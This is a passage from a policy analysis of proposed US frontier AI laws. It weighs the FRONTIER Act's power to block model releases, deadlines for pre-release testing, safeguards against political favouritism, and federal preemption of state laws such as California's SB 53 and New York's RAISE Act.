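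A better rule would keep the deadline but let the tester extend it once, with written reasons, if early results looked alarming. Fees from developers could pay for more testing teams, as drug companies' fees help pay for FDA reviews. When there are too few teams to test every model promptly, they should start with models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

The FRONTIER Act partly avoids the staffing problem by making developers pay for assessors. But those assessors mainly review the company at intervals, not each model before launch. A developer with six releases a year could put out three between regular reports, unless officials ordered an extra assessment.

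### The case against a blocking power

The most serious objection to the FRONTIER Act is the risk of political favouritism, because the secretary who would issue its orders holds the same office that sent the June letter to Anthropic. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but would also appoint that person and could ignore the advice. When Cruz blocked Warner's bill, he complained that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

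Supporters of a blocking power can answer that officials already influence releases without any rules, so a statute would restrain them more than empower them. This argument is only partly convincing, because the FRONTIER Act would replace a legally doubtful power with a legally sound one, which officials may use more often. Cruz's point about judges suggests a better safeguard. In federal court, an emergency restraining order issued without notice normally lasts only 14 days before a judge must review it. A similar limit on provisional orders would let officials act overnight but make them defend the decision while it still mattered.

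Another objection is that blocking a model also keeps it from defenders. A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, by which time attackers might have an open model nearly as good. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by allowing partial orders. The secretary could block public access but let hospitals and software companies use the model to find flaws in their own systems. This again raises the question of who chooses the trusted users, so such an order should state the criteria for access.

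Blocking an American model can also help foreign developers. Cruz presented AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and an American order would have little effect on a Chinese company like Moonshot AI. The secretary should not issue an order if a downloadable foreign model can already cause the same harm. The case for an order is much stronger if the American model is the first with a dangerous ability. Hawley, who is no less concerned about China than Cruz is, used national security to argue for mandatory testing before release.

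### State law and the stalled talks in the Senate

The dispute over state law has been at least as hard to settle as the one over blocking. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing their own duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks, which would displace much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. This preemption has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years. General state laws would still apply, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also receive incident reports and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day, tougher than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

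Advocacy groups want to keep stronger state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders. The letter asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Cruz opposes letting states go further and said that federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

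Cruz was working on a separate bill with Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported in mid-September that negotiators were considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

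In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" after a White House lunch with AI executives, but he did not promise legislation. Schatz wanted the Senate to take up the issue in the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. By then, members were already discussing what the next Congress would do, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The article cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. That support does not settle who should be able to block a model or whether states may set stricter rules.
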